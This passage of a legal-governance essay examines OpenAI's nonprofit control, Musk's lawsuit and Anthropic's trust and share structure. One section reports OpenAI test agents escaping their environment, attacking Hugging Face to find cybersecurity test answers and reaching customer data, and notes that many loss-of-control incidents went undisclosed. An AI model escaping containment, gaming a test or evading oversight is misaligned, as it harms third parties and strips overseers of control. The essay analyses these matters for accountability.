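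The agreement also gives Bonta at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its own power to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement doesn't let him veto a change, so he would have to persuade a court to stop it.

Bonta and Jennings are both elected, which partly answers Friedman's legitimacy argument and is an advantage over a board that chooses its own members. But each answers to the voters of a single state. The agreement with California keeps OpenAI's headquarters there, which is good for California but has little to do with whether AI benefits humanity. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed keeping the headquarters in the state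 among his achievements.

### One year of the new structure

When OpenAI completed the deal, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This is a little unfair to the directors of 2023, who tried to do so, but it is a reasonable worry about their successors, most of whom sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

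By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors were also directors of the company, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign document by critics of the restructuring. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee who joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026. California's agreement had called for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. This could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, but even the report card accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. It criticizes OpenAI for doing the bare minimum and doing it late, during the uproar over the July cyberattack.

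Bonta and Jennings accepted the overlap, so it does not break the agreement. The agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, and it requires most of the company's directors to be independent. But the company's board decides which of its members are independent. Training is also a weak remedy when the same directors have to approve the company's plans on one board and check them on the other.

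OpenAI has consistently denied any breach. In a letter to Bonta answering critics of its earlier plans, it said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI, 2025).

A sharper complaint concerns OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card* dates the contract to about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. In May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). Withholding details could have consequences because Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts.

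Fried told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board of 2023, so a future group could do great damage to investors. Critics of the restructuring have almost the opposite worry, that the directors are too close to the company. Both concerns arise because the directors answer only to each other and two state officials.

Investors will care about this if OpenAI sells shares to the public, as many expect. Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI's structure made it hard to get a good price and the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October agreement. OpenAI would need consent from Bonta or his successor to end California's terms. That gives the state some leverage, but OpenAI also has leverage as a large local employer that wants to go public.

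### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, but later left and now owns a competing AI company. He sued OpenAI in 2024. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) lists 21 claims, including breach of charitable trust, false advertising, antitrust violations and racketeering. The charitable trust claim bears most directly on the mission. Musk contended that OpenAI's leaders had taken his donations for a nonprofit and then used the nonprofit to build a business.

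In April 2025 California Attorney General Bonta's office declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, according to *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Mathew, 2025). *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) reports that OpenAI later told the court Musk was trying to "usurp" the authority of California and Delaware. It is sensible for the law to limit who can sue a charity, since otherwise any donor, including one who owns a rival, could take its directors to court. But the limit also means that nobody can step in when an attorney general settles for too little.

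The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity" and asked for OpenAI to return to a nonprofit structure, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). In May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

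The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, and whether a donor can undo a restructuring that two attorneys general have accepted. Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could decide either question. OpenAI moved away from its original form gradually, with a for-profit arm in 2019, a $10 billion investment from Microsoft in 2023 and a new structure in 2025. Musk's loss suggests that such gradual change makes it hard for other donors to sue, because they have little proof of a broken promise after the first step and may miss the deadline if they wait for more.

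### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

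California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

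OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last point, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Under the 2025 agreement, senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. If his account is right, he has learned little under those terms about the risk that mattered most in 2026.

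The Foundation's power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI had not released these models. The safety committee's authority to review how OpenAI develops models was more relevant. That authority helps only if the committee knows what is going wrong, and in July OpenAI itself did not know for days.

Bonta brought the suit under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither law requires a company to have a public mission, so he could have brought much the same case against an ordinary software firm. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT.

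The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer misled by a false assurance. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could constrain OpenAI more than its promise to benefit humanity does, because it could specify how the company must isolate and monitor its tests.

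Friedman could hardly object to the state enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to others. But "unfair" and "nuisance" are broad terms, and no legislature wrote them with escaped AI agents in mind. If the case reaches judgment, a San Francisco court will have to decide how carefully a company must test its most capable models.

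## Can a public benefit charter and a trust withstand investors and rivals?

Two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's mission because a charity controls the company. No charity controls Anthropic, a for-profit company that promised in its charter to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit, and created a trust to choose most of its directors. It began selling shares to the public in November 2026.

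### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider workers or the public only as far as this benefits shareholders financially. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but the statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, does not set how much weight each must get. A board could therefore give the public benefit very little weight and still claim to have balanced the three.

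Directors also get strong protection. Under a standard close to the business judgment rule, they meet their duties to shareholders if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a sensible person could approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when the directors have no conflict of interest. This matters because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

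The first ruling on what a PBC's directors owe shareholders in a change of control came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. It accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. The lenders could convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 funding round. In an ordinary company, the *Revlon* rule would have required the directors to seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule does not fit a PBC because its directors must consider more than price. He dismissed the shareholders' suit because they had challenged only the directors' search for better offers and never alleged that the directors had ignored the public benefit or the people affected, according to Cooley's *Court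 Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026). He left open whether a looser form of heightened review might apply in a later case.

The ruling would help an AI company's directors turn down a high bid from a buyer they considered reckless. But the statute would give a board that put profit first much the same defence against a shareholder who thought it had neglected the mission.

A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets its own objectives and chooses how to measure its progress. The statute doesn't require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it, although the company's charter or bylaws may.

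### Who can sue?

Under the statute, a PBC's directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. So although Anthropic's intended beneficiary is humanity, no member of the public can sue as a beneficiary. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

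While Anthropic was private, shareholders needed 2% of the company to sue, a stake worth about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Going public cut the required stake by a factor of nearly 10,000, to $2 million, or 24,097 shares at the $83 offer price that Anthropic (2026) announced. At that price, 2% of the company would have cost roughly $28 billion.

A campaign group could therefore gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of shares. It would have to buy them in advance, because Delaware generally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. It would then face the same protections that defeated MPower's shareholders. An investor who thought Anthropic was spending too much on safety could sue on the same terms.

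On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits have no standing to claim that Anthropic has broken its promise to benefit humanity, which would be the most natural complaint against it. Anthropic's charter therefore gives them no better claim against it than they have against Google or Meta, which never made such a promise. California's Unfair Competition Law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which is hard to show when most of the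 feared harm lies in the future.

A company can also give up its benefit status. Elon Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, but CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Delaware made dropping the status easier in 2020, when it stopped requiring more than an ordinary majority of shareholders to approve the change.

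### Who controls Anthropic now?

Anthropic did not think PBC status was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the status does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". So Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

Anthropic's public offering closed on November 20, 2026. Together with a private sale to seven technology companies, it raised about $119.5 billion before costs. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, set out five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from economic rights.

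| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
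| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The cover of the October filing did not specify the size of the trust's majority. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus gives the trust four of the seven seats, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) gives the same figure. The general vote fills the other three, and the founders can win it without anyone else's support. One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, which matters because without that seat the trust would choose only three directors.

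A vacancy can have the same effect. A director chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties. So for several months the trust had the right to a majority but did not have one. The old charter also gave preferred shareholders their own seat, which Razavi held. The founders now control the vote for all three seats that the trust does not fill.

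Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Several of the companies that bought Class N shares in November also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A supplier could use such terms to press for changes without a seat on the board. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them this way.

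Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' share by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained members of the founders' company for 90 days. Each founder could give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say in how the founders' share is voted.

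The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth place was vacant at the time of the offering. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

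*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can give advice and replace directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds, although a trustee can recognise that executives are hiding something without being a machine learning researcher. Friedman's legitimacy argument applies to the trustees as much as to any executive, because nobody outside the trust elects them.

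### Can anyone end the trust?

Critics doubted early on that the trust could withstand investors. In 2024 the website AI Lab Watch argued, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required both a set threshold of shareholder votes and at least 75% of the board, and called the absence of anything worse mildly reassuring.

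Investors' power to end Anthropic's trust is a central point of a 2026 paper by Reiter and Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticized OpenAI's structure. They compared Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business over that board's objections. The board sued, but the sale stood. Anthropic's trust has a much stronger right than that board had, because it elects most of the directors of the whole company. But that right would offer little protection if the people it is meant to restrain could abolish the trust.

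Outside investors no longer appear able to override the trust by themselves. All the Class A shares together carry less than half of the general vote, and the founders own some of those shares. But a power to override the trust survived the offering. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. This moves the power from outside investors to people who work at Anthropic.

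Anthropic's founders and employees may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. But each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and many employees own stock. OpenAI's staff also had money at stake when they helped defeat their board in 2023. Anthropic's founders and employees, who can overrule the trust, would be the people most likely to resist if the trustees ever tried to remove a popular chief executive.

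When the founders' share eventually lapses, the public's shares will control the general vote, and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor would need years to replace even the directors whom shareholders elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company by then. The filing also covers what happens if someone not bound by the mission comes to hold the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those provisions alone leave them a great deal of freedom.

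### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), the announcement also mentioned further steps of 2% but did not give their baseline or say who would govern the fund. The later filing put 846.8 million Class N shares into the fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

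The fund resembles the stake that OpenAI's nonprofit accepted in place of the profit cap, but its share of the company is about a fifth as large. It also carries no general vote, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets, a company would owe more than 5% of its profits once those profits exceeded about 1.3% of gross world product. Below that level, which no company has yet reached, a 5% stake entitles the fund to more than the clause would.

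It also fits Friedman's agency argument neatly. Stockholders had to approve the gift, and anyone who bought at $83 could read about it first.

### Takeovers and amoral drift

In their 2017 paper on shareholder welfare, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company can become less ethical than its owners, a process they called amoral drift. In their river example, shareholders would vote against a polluting product that adds $10 million to the company's value, because a clean river is worth $18 million to them. But if a bidder who doesn't care about the river offers them $4 million more than their shares are worth, they all sell. Each shareholder owns too little to decide whether the bid succeeds, so refusing the money would not save the river. Together they gain $4 million and lose a clean river they valued at $18 million, while the bidder keeps the other $6 million from the polluting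 product.

Anthropic has largely closed the takeover route. A bidder could buy every Class A share without gaining control of the general vote or a majority of the board. After *Drakes Landing*, the directors also have no duty to take the highest price. The prospectus warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote or an election of directors.

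### Pressure from rivals

No share class protects a company from losing customers or engineers to a competitor. Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. It can pay for now, since it had $131 billion on hand in October and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering. Over the longer run, it has to keep growing very fast to pay its suppliers, and the trustees' views don't change what it owes them.

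The filing also describes a business plan that depends on speed. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic intends to use AI to improve its own AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also read the filing as ruling out most forms of slowing down unless the whole industry slows down.

Competition had already changed one of Anthropic's promises. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company replaced this with a looser policy, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead. This argument has some merit, because a cautious company that drops out leaves the race to less cautious ones. But every company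 in a race can make the same argument, so it would excuse almost any loosening.

The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque concluded in November 2026 that AI companies with quite different structures all resolve tensions between mission and profit in favour of profit. The February change fits that finding, but other decisions fit it less well. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and Claude reached the public only in March 2023. In 2026, Anthropic also put billions of dollars of revenue at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

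The most recent case came on November 30, ten days after the offering closed. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. These measures are expensive for a company with so much computing power to pay for, and they go further than Mowshowitz's reading of the filing a month earlier suggested.

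The benefit to everyone else looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals have not agreed to stop. The estimate is only a model's output, and it leaves out any work Anthropic does in that time to make its own systems safer. Still, it suggests that one company can accept a noticeable loss without slowing the field much.

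It is also hard to credit the trust or the charter with these decisions. The trust did not exist in 2022, and the chief executive announced the 2026 delay. The structure did make the delay safer for the people who chose it, because disappointed shareholders can't outvote the founders and would have a poor case in court. But it would protect the founders equally well from shareholders who wanted more caution, and the trustees could then only advise the company or replace directors.
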